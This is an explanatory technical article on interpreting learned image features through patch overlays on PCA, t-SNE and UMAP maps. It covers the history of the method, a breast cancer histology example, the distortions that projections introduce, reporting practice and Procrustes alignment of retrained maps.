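# Interpreting learned image features by overlaying patches on embedding coordinates

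## What a patch overlay shows and where the practice came from

A patch overlay is a scatterplot in which small pictures replace some of the dots. Each picture is a patch, either a rectangular piece of a larger image or a small image used whole. A machine-learning model converts each patch into a long list of numbers, and a second procedure reduces that list to two numbers, which are the patch's coordinates on the plot. Patches with similar lists tend to end up close together. Researchers, many of them in pathology and computer vision, look at what neighbouring patches have in common to try to infer what the model's numbers encode.

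A feature extractor is a function that turns a patch into numbers. Usually it is a neural network trained for some task, such as telling cancer from normal tissue, and the numbers come from one of its inner layers. It can also be a set of untrained random filters. A patch's embedding is the list of numbers the extractor produces for it, which may have 32 entries or 4,096. A projection is a method, such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, that reduces each embedding to two numbers, called the patch's feature coordinates. A response label is something else known about the patch, such as how much tumour it contains, how long the patient lived, or what rating a viewer gave it. Response labels may or may not have been used to train the extractor, which matters a lot when the plot appears to agree with them.

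### Why nobody reads the table

Embeddings are hard to interpret without a plot because, in a table with a row for each patch and a column for each entry, the columns have no headings to identify what they measure. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes such lists of values as "just vectors of unitless numbers". For example, a value of 2.3 in column 17 has no unit and doesn't correspond to a named quantity.

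Studying one column at a time does not help much either, because networks tend to spread a visual property over many columns. Carter and colleagues compare the columns to the 26 letters of the alphabet. All of English is built from these letters, but someone who wants to know what English can express is better off studying words.

Sankaran (2022), in *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings*, put something like this to the test. Sankaran generated 10,000 artificial microscope images from a short list of settings, including how many cells an image had, how large they were and how patchily they lay, and so knew every cause of variation in advance. After training several extractors on the images, Sankaran correlated each learned feature with each setting. No simple correspondence turned up. Groups of features followed patterns across several settings at once, and some features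 correlated only weakly with anything on the list. Many tracked the number of cells or the size of one cell type. Two of the settings that governed the spatial pattern were impossible to tell apart from the features, even where the features responded to them. All this was in a toy world with a complete answer key. (There is also the problem that column 17 need not mean the same thing after the next training run.)

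A projection supplies positions without labels. A viewer proposes the labels by looking at the image patches shown at those positions. Most of the problems that can arise with a patch overlay occur because this step relies on the viewer's judgment.

### Three inferences from one plot

Sankaran's breast cancer figures are a fairly typical example from a paper, with two plots for the reader to compare. The first shows a cloud of dots, each shaded by its response label. The second shows thumbnails of tissue instead of dots, with every cell coloured by type. The thumbnails are spread over the plane so that their outline roughly matches that of the cloud.

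People draw three inferences from the pair of plots and can easily switch between them without noticing. The first is about a direction, such as how the patches change from left to right across the plot. The second is about a region, such as what the patches in one corner share that patches elsewhere lack. The third is about the response, and whether that direction or corner coincides with dark dots on the companion plot.

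Shading can change smoothly across the plot without a visible matching change in the thumbnails, and the reverse can also happen. A claim about a region also needs thumbnails from outside it, since a corner full of immune cells is unremarkable if the whole plot is full of them. People draw paths across the plot after the projection is finished. Carter and colleagues trace several such paths on their own maps, including one from a single piece of fruit to many, and concede that they don't necessarily know how these paths behave in the original high-dimensional space.

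Many papers plot only coloured dots, without the image patches. *OFS* (2026), a study of skin-cancer detection, plots benign lesions as dots in one colour and malignant lesions as dots in another. The plots show that the two classes separate well in one dataset and overlap more in the other, but not what the lesions in the overlap look like or whether they are hard cases or bad photographs. Researchers draw the patches to supply this information.

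### The breast cancer example

The data behind Sankaran's figures come from Keren, Bosse and colleagues (2018), in *A Structured Tumor-Immune Microenvironment in Triple Negative Breast Cancer*. Triple-negative breast cancer lacks the three receptors that the main targeted drugs for the disease act on. Keren and colleagues measured 36 proteins in tissue from 41 patients, at a resolution finer than a single cell, so they could map where each type of cell was. They found two broad arrangements. Immune cells had infiltrated the cancer in "mixed" tumours and gathered densely along defined borders in "compartmentalized" ones. The difference correlated with patients' survival, according to Stanford's Scope blog.

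Sankaran set the protein measurements aside and kept only the map of cells, to avoid the separate and difficult problem of linking images to expression data. Each patient contributes one image of 2048 by 2048 pixels, and each pixel has a code from 1 to 7 for a category of tumour or immune cell. The codes are labels with no numerical meaning, so Sankaran converted each image into seven layers of zeros and ones, one per category. Sankaran then cut the images into patches of 512 by 512 pixels, which gives 16 per image and 656 in all if the patches do not overlap.

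Patches from 32 patients were used to train and tune the feature extractors, with four of those patients reserved for tuning. The plots show 144 patches, 16 from each of the other nine patients. Splitting by patient is the right choice here because patches from the same tumour resemble each other, and an extractor trained on one would have an unfair advantage on another. However, the map is therefore based on tissue from nine people.

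The response label for patch *i* is

y_i = log(number of tumour cells in the patch / number of immune cells in the patch).

A patch with equal numbers of tumour and immune cells scores 0. With natural logarithms, a patch with three tumour cells for every immune cell scores about 1.1, and one with the reverse ratio scores about −1.1, so the scale is symmetric around 0. The formula has no finite value when a patch lacks either kind of cell, so anyone who repeats the analysis needs a rule for such patches.

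The label *y* summarizes the same picture that the extractor receives, unlike an outcome such as survival, which happens to a patient months or years later. An extractor that could count cells would predict it perfectly. The label also ignores how the cells are arranged. Two patches with 200 tumour cells and 200 immune cells each both score 0, even if the cells are thoroughly intermingled in one and separated by a clean border in the other. Keren and colleagues had linked this contrast to survival, and it can be seen in thumbnails but not in dots shaded by *y*.

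Sankaran trained three kinds of extractor on the patches. One was a convolutional neural network, which learned to predict *y*. Another was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input without receiving *y*. The third used small random pieces of the training images as filters and fitted only a simple regression on top. For comparison, Sankaran also predicted *y* from only the share of pixels in each of the seven categories. This is a strong baseline, but it can be beaten because cells differ in size, so a share of pixels is not a share of cells. Except at the smallest model sizes, the learned features predicted *y* better, so they held information beyond colour proportions, possibly about cell size or cell boundaries. Prediction error alone cannot show which, and the overlay is one attempt to find out. Its most visible gradient ran from tumour-rich to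 immune-rich patches.

### From rendered faces to tissue slides

Researchers drew images on projected coordinates well before anyone did so with a deep network's features. In *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations* (1998), Tenenbaum rendered a computer model of a head from 10,000 viewpoints, ran the images through an early version of Isomap, a projection method, and placed 25 faces on the resulting plane. He synthesised these faces from the map instead of taking them from the original images. The plane's two axes correlated with the two viewing angles at 0.99 and 0.95.

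The better-known versions appeared back to back in *Science* on 22 December 2000. In *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) applied Isomap to 698 images of a face, each represented by 4,096 pixel brightnesses. Their figure plots every image as a blue dot and overlays a sample of the original pictures, each with a small slider beneath it showing a third dimension. Left-right pose correlated with the horizontal axis at 0.99, up-down pose with the vertical axis at 0.90, and lighting direction with the slider at 0.92. A second panel does the same for 1,000 handwritten 2s, with the bottom loop varying along the horizontal axis and the top arch along the vertical axis.

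In *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, Roweis and Saul (2000) mapped 2,000 photographs of one person's face. They printed representative faces beside circled points on the map. Along the bottom, they printed a row of faces from a single path across the map to illustrate one way pose and expression vary together.

Both maps were made from raw pixels, without a feature extractor, and the pictures were meant to persuade readers that the projection had found something real. For Isomap's faces this was hardly necessary, because the images were synthetic and the coordinates could be checked against their recorded pose and lighting. Roweis and Saul reported no such correlations for their photographs, so readers have to judge by eye whether the faces along the path form a series.

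t-SNE, now a standard projection for this kind of plot, arrived with a similar figure. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, drew 6,000 handwritten digits at their map positions and added an inset of the same map as dots, coloured by which digit each one was. They used the labels only for colour and never for position. Here, in one figure, is the pairing of pictures with a label-coloured twin that Sankaran would use for tumours. The map was meant to show that t-SNE separates natural classes better than its rivals, and for that claim there was a number as well as a picture. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour made 5.13% errors on the two map coordinates, against 5.75% on the full 784 pixels. The authors also saw finer structure, such as the slant of the 1s and the "loopiness" of the 2s. For that, the evidence is the picture.

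*Supplemental Material for Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) has more maps of this kind, including one of 20 objects photographed from 72 angles each. Images of four toy cars appear side by side, lined up by the direction the cars faced, because two different cars at the same angle have more similar pixels than one car at two angles. If the map showed only dots coloured by object, this would look like a failure to tell the cars apart, but the photographs make the reason clear. The same document also maps films and words using features that a model had learned, so it had already moved from raw data to learned features, though not for images.

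The familiar example for images is Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014). Karpathy took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and extracted a code of 4,096 numbers for each from a late layer of a trained network. t-SNE then placed photographs with similar codes close together. Two faces are neighbours on a map made from pixels because of the faces themselves and the projection, whereas neighbours on Karpathy's map are close partly because the network learned to treat them as alike, which is what people wanted to see. Carter and colleagues grant that such a map helps people infer "some ideas" about the features, but they found the link too indirect, and their activation atlases replace the photographs with synthetic images.

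Pathologists took up the idea within a few years. In *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection using nonlinear feature space dimensionality reduction*, Faust, Xie and colleagues (2018) retrained a network on 13 classes of material from brain surgery, five of them tumours and the rest things like normal tissue, blood and blank slide. They plotted 350 to 600 tiles per class from its final hidden layer, coloured by class, with example tiles inset beside the clusters. They used the map to show how the network organises tissue, and read a good deal of biology into the layout, such as tissue with few cells on the left and cell-dense tumours on the right. They also placed tiles from new slides on the map and flagged a slide as an outlier if its tiles fell between the clusters. This worked quite well as a cautious classifier, with 4% errors and 68% correct answers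 (the remainder got no single diagnosis), against 16% and 84% for the network's own scores. The clear separation between clusters is less trustworthy, because some of the white space comes from filtering the data. Before drawing the map, Faust and colleagues compared each point with its 300 nearest neighbours and removed those that strayed from their class, to weed out mislabelled or mixed tiles.

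Researchers relied more on the pictures in later tissue maps. In *Real-time intraoperative diagnosis by deep neural network driven multiphoton virtual histology* (2019), they placed every tile at its t-SNE position and identified clusters of collagen fibres, elastin fibres and vesicles by sight. In *Deep learned tissue "fingerprints" classify breast cancers by ER/PR/Her2 status from H&E images* (2020), each dot shows the network's prediction of whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. Most predictions were near zero, so the researchers hand-picked 12 clusters with strong predictions and displayed the patches nearest their centres.

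By 2021, researchers were using patch overlays to discover features that nobody had specified beforehand. *Predicting endometrial cancer subtypes and molecular features from histopathology images using multi-resolution deep learning models* (2021) projected 20,000 tiles, replaced the dots with the tiles themselves, and asked experienced pathologists to summarise each cluster. According to the paper, the model's learned features "can be observed" this way. *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* (2023), a study of many cancers, describes the same procedure in almost the same words.

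A patch overlay shows groups of tiles, and viewers infer the feature from each group. That inference can go well beyond what the overlay shows. In a skin-lesion study from January 2025, *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, melanomas formed more than one cluster on the map. The researchers speculate that one cluster consists of amelanotic melanomas, a subtype without the usual dark pigment, and add that "the network learned this autonomously", since the training data did not mention subtypes. They may well be right, but the lack of subtype labels, which makes the finding interesting, also left them with nothing to check it against.

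## How patches become points on a plane

A cluster of melanomas on a map may reflect how the lesions look, but it may also come from the four steps that turned them into points. The researcher chooses a layer of the network, averages that layer's output over all positions in the patch, collects the averages into a list of L numbers, and projects the list down to two coordinates.

### From pixels to an embedding

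A convolutional layer slides small filters over a patch. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. The sum, called an activation, is high where the local pattern matches the filter. Each filter produces a grid of activations, and pooling replaces the grid with a single number, usually its average. In Sankaran's study, the mid-sized neural networks reduce a breast cancer patch from 1,835,008 zeros and ones to 64 numbers.

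Pooling discards information about where in the patch a filter responded. An average of 0.2 can come from a weak response everywhere or a strong one in a fifth of the patch, and the embedding doesn't distinguish the two. It can therefore separate mixed from compartmentalized tumours only if some filter responds to the local pattern, such as tumour and immune cells touching.

The map also depends on which layer the features come from. Filters in early layers cover a few pixels and tend to respond to edges and colours, while later layers combine these responses over larger areas and depend more on the training task. Sankaran used the last hidden layer of the supervised network and the middle layer of the autoencoder. A property that seems missing from a map may still be present in another layer of the same network.

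Scale is another, less visible decision. If one column of the embedding runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the wide column dominates every distance. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of projection methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that changing a feature's units can strongly alter the geometry. Pooled activations have no units, so the researcher has to decide whether to rescale them.

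### The three extractors in the breast cancer example

The convolutional network computes each layer from the one before:

f_j(x) = max(0, W_j f_{j−1}(x)), starting from f_0(x) = x

Here W_j contains the filters of layer j, and the maximum replaces negative values with zero. The output of the last hidden layer, f(x), is the embedding. The network predicts the response label y as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, f(x)·β, and training adjusts the filters and the weights β to minimise the average squared error (y − f(x)·β)². If training works, patches with different labels must therefore differ at least along the direction β in the embedding, so a gradient in tumour content on this network's map is to be expected. Sankaran also warns that an overfitted network can exaggerate the differences between classes.

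The variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a patch x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over short codes z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the patch from a code. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where the average E runs over codes that the encoder produces for x. The left-hand term is high when the decoder rebuilds the patch well. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as the codes move away from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a simple bell curve. (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) Features learned this way favour whatever fills much of the picture. A rare cell type that covers few pixels barely affects the reconstruction, so the code may omit it even if it matters clinically. This extractor's map also ran from tumour-rich to immune-rich patches without any help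 from y, which suggests that the gradient is a large part of how the pictures vary and not just an imprint of the label.

For the random convolutional features, Sankaran made each of the L filters by cutting a small square snippet from a random place in a randomly chosen training image. Sliding one snippet over a new patch and averaging the activations gives one entry of the embedding. Many random snippets are useless, so this extractor needs more of them, 512 in the mid-sized version. The paper's caption describes y as a supervisory signal here too, but under the paper's own definition, y is used only afterwards, in the regression on the finished features.

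### PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Put the embeddings in a table Z, with one row for each of the n patches and one column for each of the L features, and subtract each column's average. The singular value decomposition then splits the table into three parts:

Z = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the embedding space, all at right angles, in order of how widely the patches spread along them. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure that spread, and U has one row per patch. The feature coordinates of patch i are

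(u_i1 σ₁, u_i2 σ₂)

Sankaran's printed formula adds these products together, which would leave a single number per patch. The map needs them as separate values.

Suppose σ₁ = 30 and σ₂ = 12. A patch with u_i1 = 0.10 and u_i2 = −0.05 goes at (3, −0.6). Component k accounts for a share of the total variance equal to σ_k² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If that sum is 2,000, the two plotted components account for 45% and 7%.

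Each coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so a direction means the same thing everywhere on a PCA map. A step to the right always changes the same mix of features by the same amount. The direction need not follow an axis. On the convolutional network's map, mostly-tumour patches were at the top left, immune-rich ones at the bottom right, and patches with fewer cells at the top right, so both properties varied diagonally. (The maps had already been rotated to match across retrained networks, so the horizontal axis need not be the first component.)

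The distance between two patches on a PCA map can be shorter than their distance in the embedding, but never longer. For example, two patches might differ by 3 on the first component, 4 on the second and 12 on the rest combined. They would be 5 apart on the map, since 3² + 4² = 5², but 13 apart in the embedding. Patches that are far apart on the map are therefore also far apart in the embedding, but patches that are close on the map may not be.

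Closeness on the plane is weaker evidence of similarity when the first two components account for less of the variance. In examples from de Bodt and colleagues, they accounted for 49% of the variance in a dataset of mouse brain cells, 6.6% in one of Wikipedia paragraphs, and 5.8% in one of human genomes. On the genome map, one population overlapped with others in the plane but separated from them along the third component. A patch overlay with a similarly low share could place two unrelated kinds of tissue side by side.

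### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE gives up on most distances and tries to keep near neighbours together. It starts by converting distances between embeddings into affinities. If d_ij is the distance between patches i and j, the affinity of i for j is

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2s_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik² / 2s_i²)

For each patch i, these affinities add up to 1, so they work like shares of attention that i divides among the other patches. The bandwidth s_i controls how quickly the shares fall with distance. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours per patch. A patch that gives equal shares to 30 others and nothing to the rest has a perplexity of exactly 30. The algorithm searches for the s_i that produces the requested value, so bandwidths are narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones. It then makes the affinities symmetric:

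p_ij = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n

The map has affinities of its own. With e_ij as the distance between two points on the plane,

q_ij = (1 + e_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + e_kl²)⁻¹

t-SNE moves the points to make the two sets of affinities agree, by minimising

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

In effect, points attract each other according to their input affinity, and all points repel one another. A pair with a high p_ij adds a lot to the sum if the map separates it. A pair with p_ij near zero adds almost nothing wherever its points end up, and only the general repulsion keeps them apart. Nothing in the objective ties a wide gap on the page to any particular distance in the embedding. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can produce clusters that are absent from the data, and that its settings can strongly affect the picture. (The result also depends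 on where the points start, because the objective has many local minima.)

UMAP works in a similar way. It links each patch to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then lays out the graph by pulling linked patches together and pushing all patches apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes clusters tighter, and most other differences matter little.

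Both methods can split a continuous gradient into separate clusters. In the genome example, a child whose parents come from different continents may land inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A patch that is half tumour and half immune tissue could do the same, and a viewer would then see two kinds of tissue with nothing in between. In another of the review's examples, methods built for developmental data showed cells sampled over 120 days as a continuous path, but t-SNE showed them as separate clusters.

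De Bodt and colleagues measured this trade-off by scoring six methods on four datasets. They used two measures: the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remain neighbours on the map, and the correlation between distances before and after projection. t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances, had the highest correlations.

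| What the viewer sees | On a PCA map | On a t-SNE or UMAP map |
|---|---|---|
| Two patches close together | They match on the plotted components and may differ on others | They are probably near neighbours in the embedding |
| Two patches far apart | Their embeddings are at least that far apart | They are probably not near neighbours, and the distance has no scale |
| A change from left to right | The same mix of features changes everywhere | The change may be real locally, but the direction has no fixed meaning |
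| A wide gap between groups | The groups differ along a straight direction | The groups may be distinct, but the width of the gap has no meaning |

### Why some neighbours end up in the wrong place

The table says "probably" because no method can always keep neighbours together on a plane. In a space with 64 dimensions, a patch can have many neighbours that lie within some distance r of it but more than r from each other. A plane has room for at most five such neighbours, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the patch.

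Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalised this kind of argument. They treated a dataset as a graph that links neighbours, and asked how many dimensions a map needs to keep linked points closer than some threshold and unlinked points further apart. They also considered a looser version in which the two ranges of distances can overlap. For almost all graphs with n points, even the looser version needs a number of dimensions that grows like log n. Clear clusters do not generally remove the problem. They conclude that two- and three-dimensional plots are "doomed to misrepresent a portion of the neighborhood structure".

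That is a fair conclusion about typical large graphs, but it applies less to a particular patch overlay. "Almost all graphs" means graphs with links placed at random, and tissue embeddings are not random. Chains and rings of neighbours, for example, fit easily in a few dimensions. The bound for sparse graphs is also weak at small sizes. For 144 patches with ten neighbours each, it comes to less than one dimension, so it does not rule out a faithful map of Sankaran's nine held-out patients. It is better to measure how many neighbours a given map preserves.

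*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) considers data with no structure: points scattered evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Nearly all of these points are far from each other, but when enough of them are placed on a map of limited size, most land right beside a point that was not close to them originally. This holds for every projection method. On a densely filled overlay, each patch has something next to it whether or not the embedding contains anything similar.

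Li and Mossel also proved that if all points are equally far apart, the best possible map by t-SNE's own objective puts them all in the same spot. The same happens with any data if the perplexity is at least n − 1 for n points, which is an possible mistake with a small set of patches. For random points on a sphere with a fixed bandwidth, almost all of them collapse into a tiny ball. Real runs usually set the bandwidth through the perplexity and may stop at a local minimum, so these results don't predict what users will see. Their experiments mostly point to a milder failure, in which t-SNE separates two broad groups but jumbles the neighbours within each.

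### Strong and weak clusters can give the same t-SNE map

A more practical problem is that a t-SNE map does not reveal how distinct its clusters are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to a property of the input affinities, which stay the same when a constant C is added to every squared distance. The numerator of p(j | i) becomes

exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2s_i²) = exp(−C / 2s_i²) × exp(−d_ij² / 2s_i²)

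The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2s_i²), so it cancels. The perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the bandwidth search returns the same s_i. Each arrangement of points therefore keeps the same objective value, and t-SNE can settle on the same maps as before.

Suppose a patch has two others at squared distances of 1 and 9, and 2s_i² = 4. The two terms are e^(−1/4) ≈ 0.779 and e^(−9/4) ≈ 0.105, which give affinities of 88% and 12%. If we add 100 to both squared distances, making them 101 and 109, the terms become tiny, but their ratio is still e² ≈ 7.4, so the affinities are still 88% and 12%. The distances, however, have gone from 1 and 3 to about 10.05 and 10.44, so the farther patch is now only 1.04 times as far away as the nearer one, instead of three times.

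The silhouette score is a standard measure of clustering. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts the average distance within the point's own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. If the nearer patch stands for the point's own cluster and the further patch for the other cluster, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues proved that any clustered dataset has an "impostor" with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity and a silhouette score as close to zero as desired.

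We can build such an impostor by giving every patch one extra feature of its own, equal to √50 for that patch and 0 for all the others. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two patches. The groups are still there, but patches in the same group now differ so much that a patch's group explains very little about it.

Whether this is a defect depends on where the extra distance comes from. Random noise spread over thousands of features adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so disregarding it is useful. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that t-SNE maps of two groups hardly change as the number of dimensions rises from 250 to 4,000 and the distances become more similar. But if the extra distance reflects real differences between patches, the same map makes the groups look far more uniform than they are, and a reader cannot tell from the map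 which is the case.

An impostor was also built for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in the impostor data were much less separate. Still, adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, so every cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbour as before, the same second-nearest, and so on.

In a patch overlay, adjacent patches can therefore support a claim about which patches are most alike, but not about how much more alike they are than others. Two neighbouring patches full of immune cells may well be among each other's closest matches in the set, yet the difference between their similarity to each other and their similarity to a tumour patch across the map could be 4% or 200%. Looking at the thumbnails does not resolve this, because the viewer judges by visible similarity and the extractor's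 measure of similarity may be quite different.

Checking the original embeddings can help, most simply by computing the silhouette score or just the average distances within and between the groups. PCA's variance shares are also informative, because adding C to every squared distance adds C/2 to every squared singular value. In the earlier example, the first two components accounted for 52% of the variance. With 144 patches and C = 100, their share would drop to 12.5%, while the t-SNE map would stay the same.

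Researchers often run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In Bergam and colleagues' tests, datasets with very different separation still produced similar maps after this step. UMAP does not have the exact property, but its map of the impostor cells also looked much like the original, though the clusters were in different positions.

Nearly identical data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and made versions with slightly changed distances, so that the squared distances in any two versions differed by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew strikingly different shapes. Distances in high-dimensional embeddings can also be nearly equal, so it's worth checking how much they vary before explaining a shape.

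### Outliers and a single added point

Even if a patch of folded tissue or pen ink has an embedding unlike any other, t-SNE often won't place it alone at the edge of the map. Each patch's affinities add up to 1 however remote it is, so even an extreme outlier is pulled toward a full set of neighbours.

Bergam and colleagues measured an outlier's separation by dividing the width of the empty band between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points. They proved that on a t-SNE map this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 for large datasets, no matter how extreme the input. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP behaved like t-SNE but tended to put outliers deeper inside clusters. One advantage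 of drawing patches is that a viewer can easily see ink in a thumbnail that a dot would hide, provided that the thumbnail is among those shown.

A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than one far away. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups as expected. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map barely changed.

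This happens because two random points in high-dimensional space are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the average, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes up affinity that would otherwise go to members of the same group. At a perplexity of 1, the added point takes all of that affinity, and a clustered dataset can provably become impossible to tell apart from one with no clusters. Experiments at ordinary perplexities showed similar damage.

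They placed this point deliberately, and a real patch is unlikely to fall exactly on the average. With 2,225 news articles, it took 220 added points, each an average of several articles, to halve the map's silhouette score. UMAP was also less sensitive than t-SNE to a single point. Still, the result is a reason not to add an average embedding to the data as a reference marker before running t-SNE.

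### Common mistakes and how to report a map

Researchers often read more from these plots than the methods support. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of a plot was to compare clusters, in 46 papers. In 34, researchers gave meaning to whole regions or axes.

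Cashman and colleagues found papers that treated the distance between two t-SNE or UMAP clusters as a measure of how different they are, or labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" as if each measured something. Some papers treated the four quadrants of a plot as four clusters, and others ran statistical tests on the projected coordinates. One group used an autoencoder to reduce each frame of mouse brain imaging to two numbers, then drew conclusions from how widely the frames spread on the plane under different conditions, although the autoencoder may have distorted those distances. Many papers left out settings such as the perplexity, so readers can't tell whether the authors used the defaults or picked the values that gave the most convenient picture. Cashman and colleagues call misinterpretation common but do not count the papers that made each mistake, and their sample was not specifically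 about images.

They also consider it a misuse to look for clusters with PCA, because other methods do this better in benchmarks. This seems too strict for overlays. PCA can hide clusters by projecting them on top of each other, but a clean gap on a PCA map corresponds to a real gap in the embedding, which t-SNE does not guarantee.

Several recommendations from de Bodt and colleagues apply to patch overlays. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, they advise removing the tick marks and suggest dropping the axis labels too. On PCA maps, they recommend labelling each axis with its component number and share of variance. One unit should normally have the same length on both axes. In the earlier example, with singular values of 30 and 12, the cloud of patches is two and a half times as wide as it is tall. A square panel would stretch it vertically, making a minor difference look as important as the main one.

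The review advises running clustering, regression or classification on the higher-dimensional data rather than on the two plotted coordinates, since any distortion in the coordinates carries over into the result. Authors should report the software version and settings, and if the map is central to their argument, they should add a measure of its quality, such as the variance explained or the fraction of nearest neighbours preserved. The review also suggests publishing maps from other methods or settings as a supplement. For an overlay, that could mean drawing the same patches at their PCA and t-SNE positions, so that readers can see which groups appear in both.

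## Whether a retrained model gives the same map

Retraining a network can break up a group of patches that appeared on both the PCA and t-SNE maps of the original embeddings. To measure how far patches move between training runs, Sankaran trained each kind of breast cancer extractor 100 times and drew an ellipse around each held-out patch's positions.

### Three sources of change

Using data from different patients can change a map, because the network learns from different images and the researcher plots different patches. Retraining on the same images can change it too. A network starts from random weights and usually receives its training images in random order, so it ends up with different filters each time. t-SNE and UMAP also use random numbers and can draw the same embeddings differently on each run, whereas PCA always gives the same result for them.

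An analyst can separate the effects of the projection, the training seed and the choice of patients by changing one at a time, either by rerunning the projection on the same embeddings, retraining on the same images with a new random seed, or repeating everything with new patients. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) did part of this for projection methods in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*. They made many slightly altered versions of each dataset and ran t-SNE and UMAP with five random seeds on every version, so they could compare the effects of the data and the seed.

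A method without any randomness can still be very sensitive to the data. Hasan and colleagues used PCA to map 6,188 cells from a worm, and the map showed several paths along which different neurons develop. After they added duplicates of 1% of the cells, mostly unusual ones, only one path remained clearly visible. Something similar could happen to an overlay that includes 16 patches from one odd tumour, or a dozen from the same fold in the tissue.

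### Why feature 7 does not stay feature 7

Suppose a convolutional network has 64 filters in its last hidden layer. If we swap filters 7 and 12, along with their weights in β, the prediction f(x)·β stays the same. Training doesn't favor any of the roughly 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so which filter ends up in column 7 depends on the random start. We can also double a filter's output and halve its weight without changing the prediction. With random convolutional features, the mismatch between runs is even plainer because each run cuts new snippets.

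Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that many training objectives depend only on the distances or dot products between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together changes neither, so two equally good runs can differ by any rotation, and each column in one run may be a mixture of all the columns in the other.

PCA removes much of this problem. Reordering or rotating the columns of the embedding table Z amounts to multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix Q, and

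ZQ = U Σ (QᵀV)ᵀ

The matrices U and Σ are the same as before, and the feature coordinates depend only on those two. Two maps can therefore match even if no column in one run matches any column in the other. (Rescaling single columns is different, and does change the map.)

Two PCA maps of nearly the same data may look different. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so one map can be a mirror image of the other. When two components have almost equal variance, according to *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction*, a slight change in a single observation can produce completely different directions, although the plane they span keeps its meaning. If the map plots those two components, it only rotates. If they are the second and third, the vertical axis of a retrained map may show a different property, and rotating the map won't recover the old one. Comparing the second and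 third singular values before interpreting the vertical axis can reveal this risk.

### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment turns one map until it matches another as closely as possible. Let X and Y be two tables of feature coordinates for the same patches in the same order, each centred on zero. We look for the matrix R that minimises

‖X − YR‖² subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all the squared entries. The condition on R allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the distances within each map stay the same. The solution takes one singular value decomposition of a 2-by-2 table:

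if YᵀX = U S Vᵀ, then R = U Vᵀ

*The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) gives a proof. Expanding the square shows why the result holds, since only one term depends on R. This term is smallest when the trace of RᵀYᵀX, the sum of its diagonal entries, is largest. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into that of S VᵀRᵀU. The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which happens at R = UVᵀ.

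For example, take four patches at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on one map. A second run gives the same map after a quarter turn, with the patches at (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Then

YᵀX = [0, −2; 18, 0] and R = [0, −1; 1, 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying (0, 3) by R gives (3, 0), and the other three patches also return to their places.

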